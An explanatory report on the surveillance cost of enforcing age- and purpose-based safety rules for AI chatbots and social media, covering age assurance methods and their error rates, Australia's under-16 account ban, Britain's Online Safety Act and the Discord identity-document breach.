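# The surveillance cost of making AI safety rules enforceable

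## Why enforcing a rule about AI can require data about its users

Governments and AI companies set rules for what AI systems may do, and some of these rules apply only to certain users, such as children, people who have not proved who they are, or people with a harmful purpose. To enforce such a rule, a company must collect, infer or store facts about its users to determine whom the rule applies to. The surveillance cost of a rule is the personal data needed to enforce it, along with the risk that the data leaks or that someone later uses it for another purpose.

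Few people would object to a rule that chatbots must not engage in sexual role play with minors, and some want to keep minors off chatbots altogether. According to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*, Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, asked a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 for "proper age verification" that would keep out under-18s.

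Part of the role-play rule is easy to enforce, because software can judge from the text of a conversation alone whether it has turned into sexual role play. The user's age is harder to determine, because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old type much the same things and either may lie when asked. The company therefore has to get the age from somewhere else, and it has to assess adults too, since it cannot pick out the minors otherwise. It must also treat anyone who has not passed the check as a minor. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) points out that without that default, a user could beat a face check just by sending an unreadable picture.

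The company must then be able to show a regulator that it could tell which users were minors. How much it has to show depends on the wording of the law. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts what data services may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. According to Transformer, the law's "actual knowledge" standard has in practice let companies take a ticked box at face value. The box collects almost no data, but a child can get past it with one click. The GUARD Act, a US federal bill on chatbots, would require a "reasonable age verification process". This would close the loophole but raise the question of what data the process collects.

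### Three kinds of rule

Many rules about AI can be enforced without identifying users, because they apply no matter who is using the system. For instance, a chatbot must not explain how to make a nerve agent or produce sexual images of children. The company can enforce such a rule by filtering the chatbot's inputs and outputs, and an outsider can check compliance by typing prompts and reading the answers.

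Other rules depend on a fact about the user. The role-play rule depends on age, and a rule that allows only vetted security researchers to use hacking tools depends on identity and occupation. To enforce these rules, the company needs information from outside the conversation, but it may need that information only briefly, because it only has to determine whether the user qualifies.

A rule can also depend on the user's purpose. Suppose a company forbids people from using its model to plan cyberattacks. A request to explain a network scanner looks the same from a student as from a criminal, and a careful attacker will split the job into many such requests. The purpose is visible only across the whole series, so the company has to keep the conversations, link them to one account and have software or staff review them together.

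Rewriting a rule can change what it needs. If a company bans sexual role play for everyone, it no longer has to know anybody's age: adults lose the feature and keep their privacy. Short of that, much depends on whether the rule shuts minors out or only changes what they get. Rescorla and colleagues call the milder arrangement "safer defaults" and count AI chatbots among its main uses. Users of such services often have accounts already, so an age check may take less anonymity from them, and minors have less reason to cheat if the defaults do not spoil the service. (A teenager who wants the role play still has a reason.)

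### Ways of establishing age

Age assurance means any method of establishing how old a user is or whether they are above a set age. Self-declaration, such as ticking a box, is the weakest form. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) divides the stronger methods into four groups.

Age verification relies on a document or an authoritative record. For example, the user photographs a passport or logs in to a bank that has their birth date on record and confirms it. In age estimation, a trained model predicts age from a physical trait, usually the face. Age inference deduces age from behaviour or account data, such as what a person writes about. With parental control, a parent sets limits on the child's device or approves requests one at a time.

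Writers on the subject disagree on these labels. Lueks and colleagues use "inference" from behaviour for what Transformer calls "estimation". Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, reviewed 85 publications and found "age verification" used for document checks, for guesses by an algorithm and for birthdays that users typed in themselves. A passport and a typed-in birthday can both produce the claim "over 18", and nobody can tell from the claim which one was used.

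Who sees the evidence of a user's age depends on where the check runs. Age inference usually runs on the service, which already holds the user's history. To check documents or faces, the service commonly sends the user to a third-party age verification provider, which examines the evidence and returns a yes or a no. The service then does not need to see the user's passport, but the provider learns both who the user is and which service they want to use. Rescorla and colleagues note that no technical barrier stops the two companies from matching their records.

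An age check can also run on the user's own phone, which keeps the passport or selfie there and shares only an age range. This protects data best, but Liu and Scheffler (2026) warn in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* that the phone may be unable to confirm with the issuer that a document is still valid, and that the user may tamper with the phone.

In another arrangement, an issuer checks the user's age once and puts a credential, a digitally signed statement, on the user's phone. The phone can later present a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the user is old enough. Bellovin (2025) writes in *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification* that such a system is, to a first approximation, straightforward to build, but that the legal, economic and social obstacles are "formidable, and possibly insurmountable".

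Lueks and colleagues prefer checks on the device or through credentials to checks at the moment of access, because a third party involved in every access can track people. They would make an exception for inference by a platform that already has the data. But if the result of a check is stored, an adult who helps a child once can unlock the child's phone for months.

### Errors and later uses of the data

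In an age check, a false positive is an adult classed as a minor, and a false negative is a minor whom the check misses. (Rescorla and colleagues use "false reject" and "false accept" instead, because people mix up which result counts as positive.) A company can reduce one error at the expense of the other by moving its threshold, but reducing both requires a better method. For example, if it passes only faces that look well over 18, fewer minors get through but more young adults fail.

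The number of wrongly flagged people also depends on the base rate, the share of users who really are minors. Call it b. If a check catches a share d of the minors and wrongly flags a share f of the adults, the proportion of adults among the people it flags is

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + d·b].

If a service has a million users, 5% of them minors, and its age check catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults, it will flag 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults. Just over half of the people flagged will be adults. If 20% of users were minors, the same check would flag 180,000 minors and 40,000 adults, so adults would make up 18% of those flagged. If users can appeal only by sending in a passport, each wrongly flagged adult has to hand one over or accept the children's version.

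How data is handled after a check matters at least as much as the check itself. Retention is how long someone stores data after it has served its first purpose. Linkability is the possibility of connecting two checks, visits or records to the same person. A provider that checks someone's age for a gambling site, a dating app and a chatbot can link all three checks to that person, and this is easier when there are few providers. Rescorla and colleagues cite research in which the five largest providers covered over 70% of the US market.

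Function creep is the use of data for a purpose other than the one a company collected it for. Alexis Hancock of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gave Transformer an example that applies even to zero-knowledge proofs. If someone was under 18 last week and proves to the same verifier today that they are over 18, they have revealed roughly when their birthday is. Hancock sees no governance that would keep that information out of a profile.

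The usual answer to this problem is data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping only what a stated purpose requires. For an age rule, Rescorla and colleagues describe the minimum as the service learning only that the user is in the permitted range, and no other party learning anything. Rules about a user's purpose have no equally clear minimum, because a company has to link conversations to see a pattern across them. Designers of age credentials try to prevent this kind of linking.

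### How the methods compare

Lueks and colleagues rate the four groups as follows. "Assurance" is their word for how reliably a method establishes age.

| Method | Assurance | Side effects | Public acceptance | Where it can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age verification | High | High | High | Broadly |
| Age estimation | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low | Broadly |
| Age inference | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low | Large platforms with accounts |
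| Parental control | High, if parents enable it | Low | Medium | The child's own devices |

The low ratings for estimation are based on 2024 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which even the best algorithms missed teenagers' ages by about three to five years on average. Lueks and colleagues found no clear data on how well inference works. Because inference uses an account's whole history, a borrowed passport does not defeat it, and it can detect when a child takes over an adult's account. Chatbot companies probably hold enough text to attempt it. But it cannot assess new users, who have no history, so Rescorla and colleagues would keep it as a backup. They also conclude that no single method is enough, and that no system could keep out every minor without blocking large numbers of adults.

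The "high" acceptance of verification deserves some doubt. In a British poll that Lueks and colleagues cite, large majorities backed age checks in principle, but only 37% would show proof of age for social media and 19% for a dating app. Their account of a 2024 Australian survey is also inconsistent. In one place they report that two-thirds of adults are comfortable showing an official ID and 38% are comfortable with a face or voice scan, but in another they report that people prefer the face scan to the ID. Their account is clearer about the least accepted method, technology that tracks people's activity to guess their age, with which only about 16% were comfortable.

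Liu and Scheffler compare age-check systems by four properties. Assurance is the probability that a check catches a minor at the point of access. Business convenience is how easily a company can build or buy the check, and how few customers the check drives away. Consumer convenience is how easily lawful adults get through. Data protection falls as the check collects more sensitive information and as linkability grows. They devised the scheme to make sense of *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the June 2025 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Under the test the Court applied, such a law must not burden "substantially more speech than is necessary".

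No method of checking age does well on all four criteria. An uploaded ID is good evidence of age, but it also reveals the user's name, address and document number. A face scan is quick but less accurate, and it collects biometric data. Credentials reveal the least, but users need a suitable phone and companies have to connect to unfamiliar systems.

Tennessee's SB 1792 requires websites with a substantial portion of material harmful to minors to check a live photo of each user against the user's ID, and to verify age again after at most 60 minutes. Liu and Scheffler find that both requirements raise assurance, since a child can no longer spend an afternoon on a parent's logged-in browser. Both also make the site more burdensome to use and run, and the photo match means collecting biometric data as well as the ID. The statute further requires verifiers to keep at least seven years of "anonymized"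 age-verification data. Liu and Scheffler list no benefit to the protection of minors from this requirement, and they warn that supposedly anonymous records may still identify individuals when combined with other data.

### Proof of compliance as a record

When a legislature wants seven years of records that protect no child, it most likely wants them as evidence of compliance. *The Age-Verification Trap*, a February 2026 essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, starts from the same demand. Platforms have to prove that their users meet a minimum age, so they collect personal data, which brings them into conflict with privacy law. If a check leaves no trace, the company cannot later show that it took place. Proof of compliance is therefore itself a record about a user, and the harder a regulator presses for it, the more reason a company has to keep the data.

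Vague laws give companies another reason to keep data about their users. Most of the US state statutes that Liu and Scheffler surveyed require "reasonable" methods and set no error rate, so a company cannot know in advance what will satisfy a court, and a cautious lawyer will advise it to keep whatever might help. A passport scan would help, but a database entry of only "over 18" would do little, since Ma and colleagues found that many kinds of evidence can produce it. Rescorla and colleagues also observe that to stop a child from retrying a face scan until it errs, a company has to track failed attempts, and so keep a record of the users most likely to be children.

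Most state age-verification laws address part of the privacy risk by limiting the data companies can keep. Of the 25 states with such laws in force in January 2026, 18 forbid companies to keep personal information after the check, and another five forbid them to keep verification data at any time. Companies in these 23 states must therefore check users' ages without keeping the evidence that they did so.

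One objection is that a regulator can test a system without seeing its users' data. It could run an age check on volunteers whose ages it knows and count the errors, or open test accounts while posing as a child. Australia's online safety regulator takes this position in its guidance on the country's minimum age for social media, which the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age* page dates to 16 September 2025. The regulator does not expect platforms to keep personal information from individual checks. The eSafety Commissioner's *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry* says the regulator will judge "systems and processes", not individual accounts. The Age Verification Providers Association, an industry body, points to a certification scheme, running since 2018, in which accredited auditors examine providers' accuracy and data handling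 in advance.

For routine supervision, an age check's error rate in a good test seems more useful to a regulator than a large collection of passport scans. But after a particular child has been harmed, a court will want to know what the company knew about that child, and an average error rate can't show that.

Testing does not remove the need for the records that a company uses to follow a rule. The Australian guidance also expects platforms to stop under-16s from signing up again after their accounts are removed, and a platform can hardly do that without keeping some information about them. The gap between what an auditor needs to see and what a company needs to keep is even wider for rules about purpose. An auditor could plant a fake attacker among the users and check whether the company notices, without reading any real conversations, but the company can pass that test only by storing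 and searching its real users' conversations.

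## Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s

Australia was the first country to bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts. The ban, in force since 10 December 2025, covers social media rather than AI chatbots, but platforms enforce it partly with AI. It has also produced unusually detailed evidence of what happens when a government requires age checks and lets companies choose the method.

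### What the law requires

Part 4A of the Online Safety Act requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation of the ban by the online safety regulator, eSafety, lists ten platforms that eSafety considered subject to it: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. When the ban began, a platform risked a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The duty covers only accounts, so a 12-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in.

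The statute does not specify how platforms must check ages, but it restricts the data they can demand and how it is used. A platform may ask for government ID only if it also offers a reasonable alternative, such as a face scan. A platform or outside provider that collects personal information for an age check needs the person's specific consent for almost any other use, and must destroy the information once it has served its purpose.

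These limits protect passports and selfies much more than posts and viewing histories, which platforms were collecting for advertising and recommendations long before the ban. General privacy law still applies to that material, but a platform does not have to delete a teenager's posts because it used them to guess the teenager's age. A company that wants to avoid handling sensitive new data therefore has a good reason to start by inferring age from data it already holds.

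### How platforms checked ages

In August 2025 eSafety began telling platforms to prepare to find and remove under-16s' accounts, prevent them from opening new ones and handle appeals fairly. It said a self-declared age would not be enough. eSafety's *Australia makes history with the social media minimum age* says platforms could apply several methods to an account over days or weeks.

Platforms are meant to start with data they already have. Software infers a rough age band from an account's activity, and the platform asks only the users who seem young to scan their face or show a document. Most adults never have to hand over anything new, but a child whom the software mistakes for an adult never reaches the more accurate check.

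Many of the early removals may not have required platforms to infer anyone's age. Platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and over 310,000 more by March, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia's new social media law beginning to have an impact*. In a comment in Biometric Update's *Survey shows social media firms ignoring Australia's minimum age law*, the Age Verification Providers Association describes the 4.7 million as "honest kids" who had registered with an age below 16. The association's members sell age checks, so it has an interest in saying that platforms did too little. If its description is right, the largest wave of removals required no new data, but it fell on the children who had told the truth. Some children also kept their accounts because they had lied about their age years earlier. A ten-year-old who claimed to be 13, the usual minimum age,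 would appear as 16 three years later.

Meta has since looked for children who did not declare their age. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s. Meta's AI scans posts, bios and captions for clues such as birthday parties and school grades. Meta later put the first-year figure at 1.5 million teen accounts, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*.

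### The technology trial

Before the ban began, the government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings*. The technologies included document checks, age estimation from faces and hand movements, and age inference from existing information. Testers tried the software on more than 1,000 Australians. The summary of the *Age Assurance Technology Trial* concludes that age assurance can work "privately, efficiently and effectively" in Australia and that no substantial technological limitation prevents its use.

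The details on facial estimation are less encouraging for a limit of 16. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification estimation* quotes the trial team on a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, where the software is much less certain. For a limit of 16, the zone runs from about 13 to 19 and includes every 13-, 14- and 15-year-old. If a platform passes only faces that look 18 or 19, it sends many 16- and 17-year-olds, who are allowed accounts, to a further check, which under the statute cannot consist of government ID alone.

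Particle.news' *Australia's Age Assurance Trial Finds Tech Viable* gives a rough measure of the error, reporting preliminary results in which face scans were accurate to within 18 months in 85% of cases. If the remaining errors are split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, a child of fourteen and a half would pass a limit set at exactly 16 about 7.5% of the time.

In March 2026 eSafety complained that some platforms let children repeat the same check until it returned an age of 16 or over, as AdNews' *Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube named over age law compliance* (2026) reports. If each scan erred independently, five attempts would raise a child's chance of passing from 7.5% to 32%. Scans of the same face are not independent, so the true figure is lower, though changing the lighting or putting on make-up could narrow the gap. To prevent retries, a platform needs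 a record of failed attempts, which is hard to reconcile with its duty to destroy age-check data.

The software was also less accurate for some groups. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D*, the volume on estimation, found that many systems were broadly fair, but some were less accurate for non-Caucasian users, older adults and female-presenting users near the age limit. It also called the under-representation of Indigenous people a continuing challenge. The Guardian analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background. According to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, this challenges the published claim of "no significant evidence" of systemic disparity across skin tone groups. The two findings could both be correct, because people with similar skin tones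 can have very different ancestry, and an average over a skin tone group can hide a high error rate for one community within it. A 17-year-old in such a community is more likely to have to produce further evidence.

The trial team also found that some providers were collecting more data than an age check needs. They were building tools so that "regulators, law enforcement or coroners" could retrace how a person had proved their age. Biometric Update's *Private effective age verification is possible* quotes the team's warning about "unnecessary and disproportionate collection and retention of data". Nobody knows in advance whose check an investigator will ask about, so these tools need records of everyone's. Those records can leak, as identity documents from Discord users did.

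The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that some members involved in the trial resigned in protest and that the trial team appointed the only peer reviewer. These objections are a reason to be careful with the trial's general conclusion, but less of a reason to doubt its findings on the grey zone and excess retention, which the team reported even though they weaken that conclusion.

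### Accounts and use after three months

eSafety published the first results of its evaluation on 31 July 2026. With Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its academic partner, it had recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and one parent of each, in November and December 2025. In March and April 2026, 1,021 of the children and their parents answered a second survey of about ten minutes each. The published comparison covers the 803 children who were still under 16.

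| Platform | Had used it in the past four weeks and held an account: before, after | Had used it in the past four weeks: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2%, 23.3% | 78.0%, 73.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6%, 23.3% | 31.5%, 27.9% |
| TikTok | 28.2%, 21.7% | 35.8%, 34.6% |
| Instagram | 21.6%, 19.3% | 26.4%, 25.5% |
| Facebook | 12.4%, 11.2% | 17.3%, 17.2% |
| Any of the ten | 52.4%, 42.1% | 85.9%, 81.5% |

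Account ownership fell by about ten percentage points, or a fifth of its starting level. In August the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, described this as a 20% decrease (MLex, 2026). Use of the restricted platforms fell by much less. About 13% of the children had given up or lost all their accounts, but most of these (10% of the sample) still used a restricted platform without an account. Another 5% had gained an account since the first survey.

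eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. Messaging did rise: 52.3% of children now used it at least daily, up from 40.5%. Parents also knew less about what their children were doing. Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

The survey relies on what children and parents report and has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the ban from that of the time of year. The children were also a few months older at the second survey, which would tend to raise account ownership, so the ban may have reduced ownership slightly more than the figures suggest. Some participants came from online panels that do not sample at random. eSafety is evaluating a law that it also enforces, though Stanford's researchers and an academic advisory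 group reviewed the work. eSafety considers it too early to judge whether the ban improves children's wellbeing, because platforms had not yet put effective checks in place.

Other evidence also suggests that the ban has had little early effect. In a separate before-and-after study by the University of Newcastle, over 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms three months into the ban. The lead investigator, Courtney Barnes, described "very little change" (University of Newcastle, *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds*, 2026). Stanciuc cites data published in August showing that teenagers' TikTok use fell by one percentage point, close to eSafety's figure of 1.2.

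eSafety learned the ban's effect on children in general by questioning a sample of families who had agreed to take part. None of this research needed the platforms' user records or identified children outside the sample. Later stages will be more intrusive because they will add phone-tracking data and administrative records.

### Fifty test accounts

The survey could not show how platforms treat new users who lie about their age. In July 2026, testers from KJR, a Melbourne firm that had worked on the technology trial, published a more direct test. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms, stating an age of 16, and were never asked for proof. The tenth platform, the Australian live-streaming service Kick, refused to create an account without proof of age, Reuters journalist Byron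 Kaye reported. Every platform turned away users who declared an age under 16.

A child could apparently sign up on those nine platforms by claiming to be 16. The evidence about any single platform is weaker, because each received only five or six test accounts if the testers spread them evenly. A platform that checked a third of its new accounts at random would have about a one in ten chance of checking none of those five or six. It is far less likely that all nine platforms missed every test account by chance.

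The test has more serious limitations than its sample size. The law allows a 16-year-old to have an account, and a new account has almost no history that software could use to infer a different age. A platform might still challenge the user weeks later. KJR's director Andrew Hammond told Kaye that some accounts received advertisements for youth banking products, which he took as a sign that the platform had registered the age range. But the platform may have used only the declared age, so the advertisements do not prove that it suspected a younger child. The test also cannot show how often platforms misjudge the ages of real children and adults, or what data they keep afterwards.

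A regulator could check compliance with test accounts, which put no real user's data at risk. For several weeks, it could run some accounts with the posts and viewing habits of a 13-year-old and others that behave like adults, then count how many of each the platform challenges. That would test the inference stage and give some idea of false positives. The main difficulty is that a tester's imitation of a 13-year-old might not trigger software that would recognise a real one.

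### Would stronger checks have worked?

Platforms may have checked too few users' ages in the ban's first months, which protected people's privacy but deprived the ban of most of its effect. eSafety's survey provides considerable support for this interpretation. Among children who still held an account, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, and 37.1% said their account listed them as 16 or over. Only 7.4% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location, and 10.9% had a parent's help in getting round the restriction. Children could choose several reasons.

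About two-thirds of the adolescents in the Newcastle study reported some age check, but that includes typing in a birthday, which eSafety had told platforms was not enough on its own. Self-declared age was the most common check, at 24–39% depending on the platform, followed by selfies at 13–27%, according to the account published by the BMJ Group.

If every child who gave "not yet asked" as a reason had lost all their accounts, ownership would have been about 21% instead of 42%. That drop is roughly the most that asking those children could have achieved, because some of them would have fooled the check.

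On the other reading, stronger checks would have failed too. Among the children who kept accounts, 18.2% said that a platform's check had got their age wrong, 12% had used a trick such as make-up or someone else's ID, and 8.5% had opened a new account after losing one. Few children needed a trick at the time, which eSafety says may explain why workarounds were rare, so they might not stay rare if every platform demanded a face scan. Kick was the only platform that required proof in KJR's test, but only six children in the survey had accounts there, too few for a useful comparison.

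The law regulates accounts, and the first reading seems better supported for them. Many children kept their accounts without having to deceive anyone at the time, and a competent check would have caught at least some of them. The second reading is more convincing for use of the platforms. In both surveys, a fifth of the children used restricted platforms without an account, so checks on account holders would not affect them. To reach them, platforms would have to check everyone who opens a page, including adults who have never registered.

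The weak checks also may not have protected much privacy. Fewer people had to hand over a passport or a selfie, but Meta's software still scanned its users' posts for signs of age. Meta would prefer a single age signal from the operating system or app store, according to Stanciuc. That would shift the work of checking ages, and much of the responsibility, from each platform to companies such as Apple and Google.

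### Enforcement and the High Court

eSafety has so far put pressure on platforms without taking any of them to court. In eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, published in March 2026, it named Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Its evidence included the companies' answers to legally enforceable requests for information. In June the government introduced a bill to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the commissioner demand board minutes and internal emails, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, reports. By October, Communications Minister Anika Wells was saying that the commissioner was using new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over the same five services. Nobody had filed it by 20 October.

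Powers of this kind could make the ban enforceable with fairly little loss of privacy for users. To argue that a company did not take reasonable steps, the regulator could use emails in which staff discuss how few accounts their software flags, without needing a file on each child.

The law also faces two constitutional challenges, which all seven judges of the High Court began hearing on 3 November 2026. The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, argues that the ban deprives millions of young Australians of the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution (McGuirk, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Reddit objects on grounds of privacy as well as political expression, and says it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms. Its lawyer told the court that the ban was "ill thought out" (AsiaOne, *Reddit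 blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026). The government defends the law as a child-safety measure.

Under the court's established approach, a law that burdens political communication must be a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, and the judges may ask whether an obvious alternative would burden that communication less. The challengers could use evidence from the ban's first months to argue that it restricts speech and achieves little, and the government could use the same evidence to argue that platforms have yet to apply the ban properly. The hearing was due to end on 4 November, with judgment to follow.

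## Britain's Online Safety Act and the Discord identity-document breach

Britain's Online Safety Act has a narrower aim than Australia's law. It requires many services to keep under-18s away from pornography and other harmful material, but sets no minimum age for social media. Since July 2025 these services have had to use "highly effective age assurance", so many adults now have to show that they are not children. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder may have obtained the identity documents of about 70,000 users, who had sent them to dispute decisions about their age.

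### What counts as "highly effective"

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. Since January 2025, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), companies that publish their own pornography have had to check visitors' ages before showing it to them. In July 2025 the duty began to apply to services that carry users' posts and are likely to attract children. Such a service must use strong age checks if it allows pornography or material on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A service that bans all such material and is able to remove it can largely avoid the checks.

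*The Safety Net* (2026), a guide by the law firm Bristows, summarises the four criteria an age check must meet. The check must be technically accurate, meaning that it gets ages right in laboratory conditions, and robust, meaning that it still does so in ordinary use. It must also be reliable, giving similar results for similar inputs, and fair, meaning that it avoids bias. For accuracy and robustness, the method must be "sufficiently capable", a phrase that does not specify an acceptable error rate.

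Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* lists seven methods that can pass. A user can match a selfie to a photo ID, have software estimate their age from their face, or use a digital identity service. A bank, a mobile network or a credit card company can confirm their age. The seventh method estimates age from an email address, typically by looking at where else its owner has used it. Ofcom rejects ticking a box to declare one's age, and it rejects debit cards because children can hold them. Age inference is not on the list, though four of the nine social media services that Ofcom studied relied on it first.

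Data protection law also applies. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, hold that a company must obey both regimes and cannot trade one off against the other. A company may process personal data for an age check if the method is necessary and proportionate to the risks on its service. In a case study from the regulators' joint forum, DRCF (2025), the ICO advised an unnamed business to write an impact assessment justifying its age checks and the degree of certainty they gave. Each company has to work out how many hours or days it is "necessary" to keep a passport scan.

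Publishers of pornography must also keep a written record of how they check ages. Ofcom's guidance says this record should be durable and up to date. It describes the method, not individual visitors.

### Sixty-nine million checks

Ofcom used its legal powers to question 32 services, which completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The sample is not representative, and Ofcom expects the national total to be much higher. Face scans were the most common method, accounting for 68% of completed checks on the pornography services. The median cost was about 6p per check.

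The monthly total of age checks peaked in August and then fell, probably because services kept a record of who had passed. This spares users a second scan, but the service has to link the result to an account or a device. Ofcom now wants services to consider repeating checks, since a child may later use an adult's account.

The number of people a service checks depends heavily on where it places the check. Five of the social media services asked for proof of age only when users tried to open adult material or features. Each month from July to November, 2–5% of their active users completed a check. Even if nobody was checked twice, that comes to only about 16% of users over the five months, and the rest used the services without providing a facial image or a document.

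The four services that relied on inference asked for even less new data, but Ofcom doubts that they identified the children using them. Ofcom asked each service how many users it was treating as children and compared the answer with its own estimate of how many children used the service. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's, though part of the gap may arise because Ofcom's estimates included people who were not logged in. The comparison needed only totals, not data on individual accounts. In July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok's age checks, according to its report *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026).

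### What changed for children

Ofcom's surveys and traffic data give a mixed picture of the first months.

| Measure | Before the July 2025 duty | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11–17 who recalled seeing harmful content in the past four weeks | 70% | 73% |
| Children aged 11–17 who saw something inappropriate that upset, scared or bothered them | 29% | 24% |
| 15–17-year-olds who visited one of the three most-used dating apps in a month | 12% | 12% |
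| Children who had met a "highly effective" check, among those who recalled being asked their age | 25% | 43% |
| Estimated daily users of VPN apps | 1.2 million | 2.2 million |

The dating figures come from fewer than 200 teenagers each time, and none of these comparisons can isolate the law's effect. Still, exposure to harmful content barely changed even as strong checks became much more common. An age check protects a child on social media only if the platform also identifies harmful posts and stops recommending them.

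The evidence on pornography is more encouraging. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Ofcom used software on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 to track their browsing. In a month, 8% visited a pornography site, and half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Loading a page that asked for proof of age could count as a visit, so many of these children probably saw no pornography.

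The other half, 4% of the sample, visited sites that let anyone in. One 14-year-old boy had used only Pornhub before the checks began and visited 25 sites afterwards. Search engines make such sites easy to find. When Ofcom searched for general pornographic terms, a third of Google's first-page results and 54% of Bing's led to sites with neither age checks nor a block on British visitors.

By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites checked ages, up from 41 the previous August. Another ten blocked visitors from Britain, which left 26 open to everyone. The number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen since January because sites without them have risen in the rankings. Among less popular sites, a quarter or fewer had checks.

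Visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after July 2025. Sites that introduced age checks lost visitors sharply, but ten of 17 sites that never introduced them gained visitors. One of the ten grew from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. Sites that obey the law therefore lose some of their visitors to competitors that ignore it.

Some of the apparent fall may be due to VPNs, since the traffic data exclude people who connected to one before browsing. Ofcom's figure of 2.2 million daily VPN users, which replaces a lower estimate from another data supplier, does not distinguish adults from children. In a separate survey in March 2026, a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the past six months, but only 5% of all those surveyed said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. Some children may have been reluctant to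 admit it.

Many of the new VPN users may well be adults who don't want to identify themselves. Among current users of online pornography who had ways around the checks, 96% were concerned about their personal data. One participant in another Ofcom study said, "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". If people like this move to sites that don't check ages, poor data protection also makes the age rule less effective.

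### Fines that few companies pay

By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total, according to a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026). Most of the early targets were small companies based abroad, some of which had arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement. Ofcom can ask a court to cut a service off from its income or block it in Britain, but an unpaid fine alone is not sufficient grounds.

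Ofcom's investigations seem to have achieved more than fines. By July, it had investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of the services had introduced age checks or blocked British users. In September, Ofcom (2026) announced a £700,000 fine for a pornography provider without age checks, plus £30,000 for ignoring a demand for information. The provider's site now has age checks. Later that month, Ofcom opened an investigation into Aylo, the much larger company that runs Pornhub.

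### How the Discord documents became exposed

Discord is popular with gamers and students, many of whom use it under a pseudonym. Users who disagreed with a decision about their age could appeal to Discord's support staff, and some sent a photo of a government ID as evidence. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says that an outside contractor, 5CA, used these photos to review the appeals. So the documents ended up in a customer-service system, where people rather than software examined them.

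*Discord confirms support vendor hack exposing user data and government IDs* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the intrusion began on 20 September 2025 and that Discord disclosed it on 3 October. The attackers wanted a ransom. On 8 October, Discord said that ID photos of about 70,000 users worldwide might have been exposed. It gave no separate figure for Britain and did not say how many of the appeals came from British age checks.

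The attackers claimed far higher figures, which BeyondMachines (2025) reports as 2.1 million government IDs and 8.4 million support tickets. A Discord spokesperson told The Record that the numbers in circulation were "incorrect and part of an attempt to extort a payment", and said the company would not pay. The attackers had a motive to overstate the figure to increase the pressure, and Discord had a motive to understate it to limit the damage. Ofcom also uses 70,000, but cites Discord for it, so its report does not confirm the number independently.

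Discord insisted that the breach was 5CA's and ended their contract. On 14 October 5CA denied that anyone had compromised its systems. Both may be partly right. Discord said it had cut off the contractor's access to "our ticketing system", and the attackers said they had got in through a support agent's account. An intruder with an agent's login could have read Discord's tickets without breaking into 5CA's computers. In that case the documents were in a system that Discord controlled, which makes its statement that "this was not a breach of Discord" hard to accept.

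The accompanying data made the ID photos more damaging. Depending on the ticket, the intruder may also have obtained the person's Discord username, email address, IP address, messages to support staff and the last four digits of a payment card. A passport scan stolen along with a username links the person's real name to what they have said under a pseudonym.

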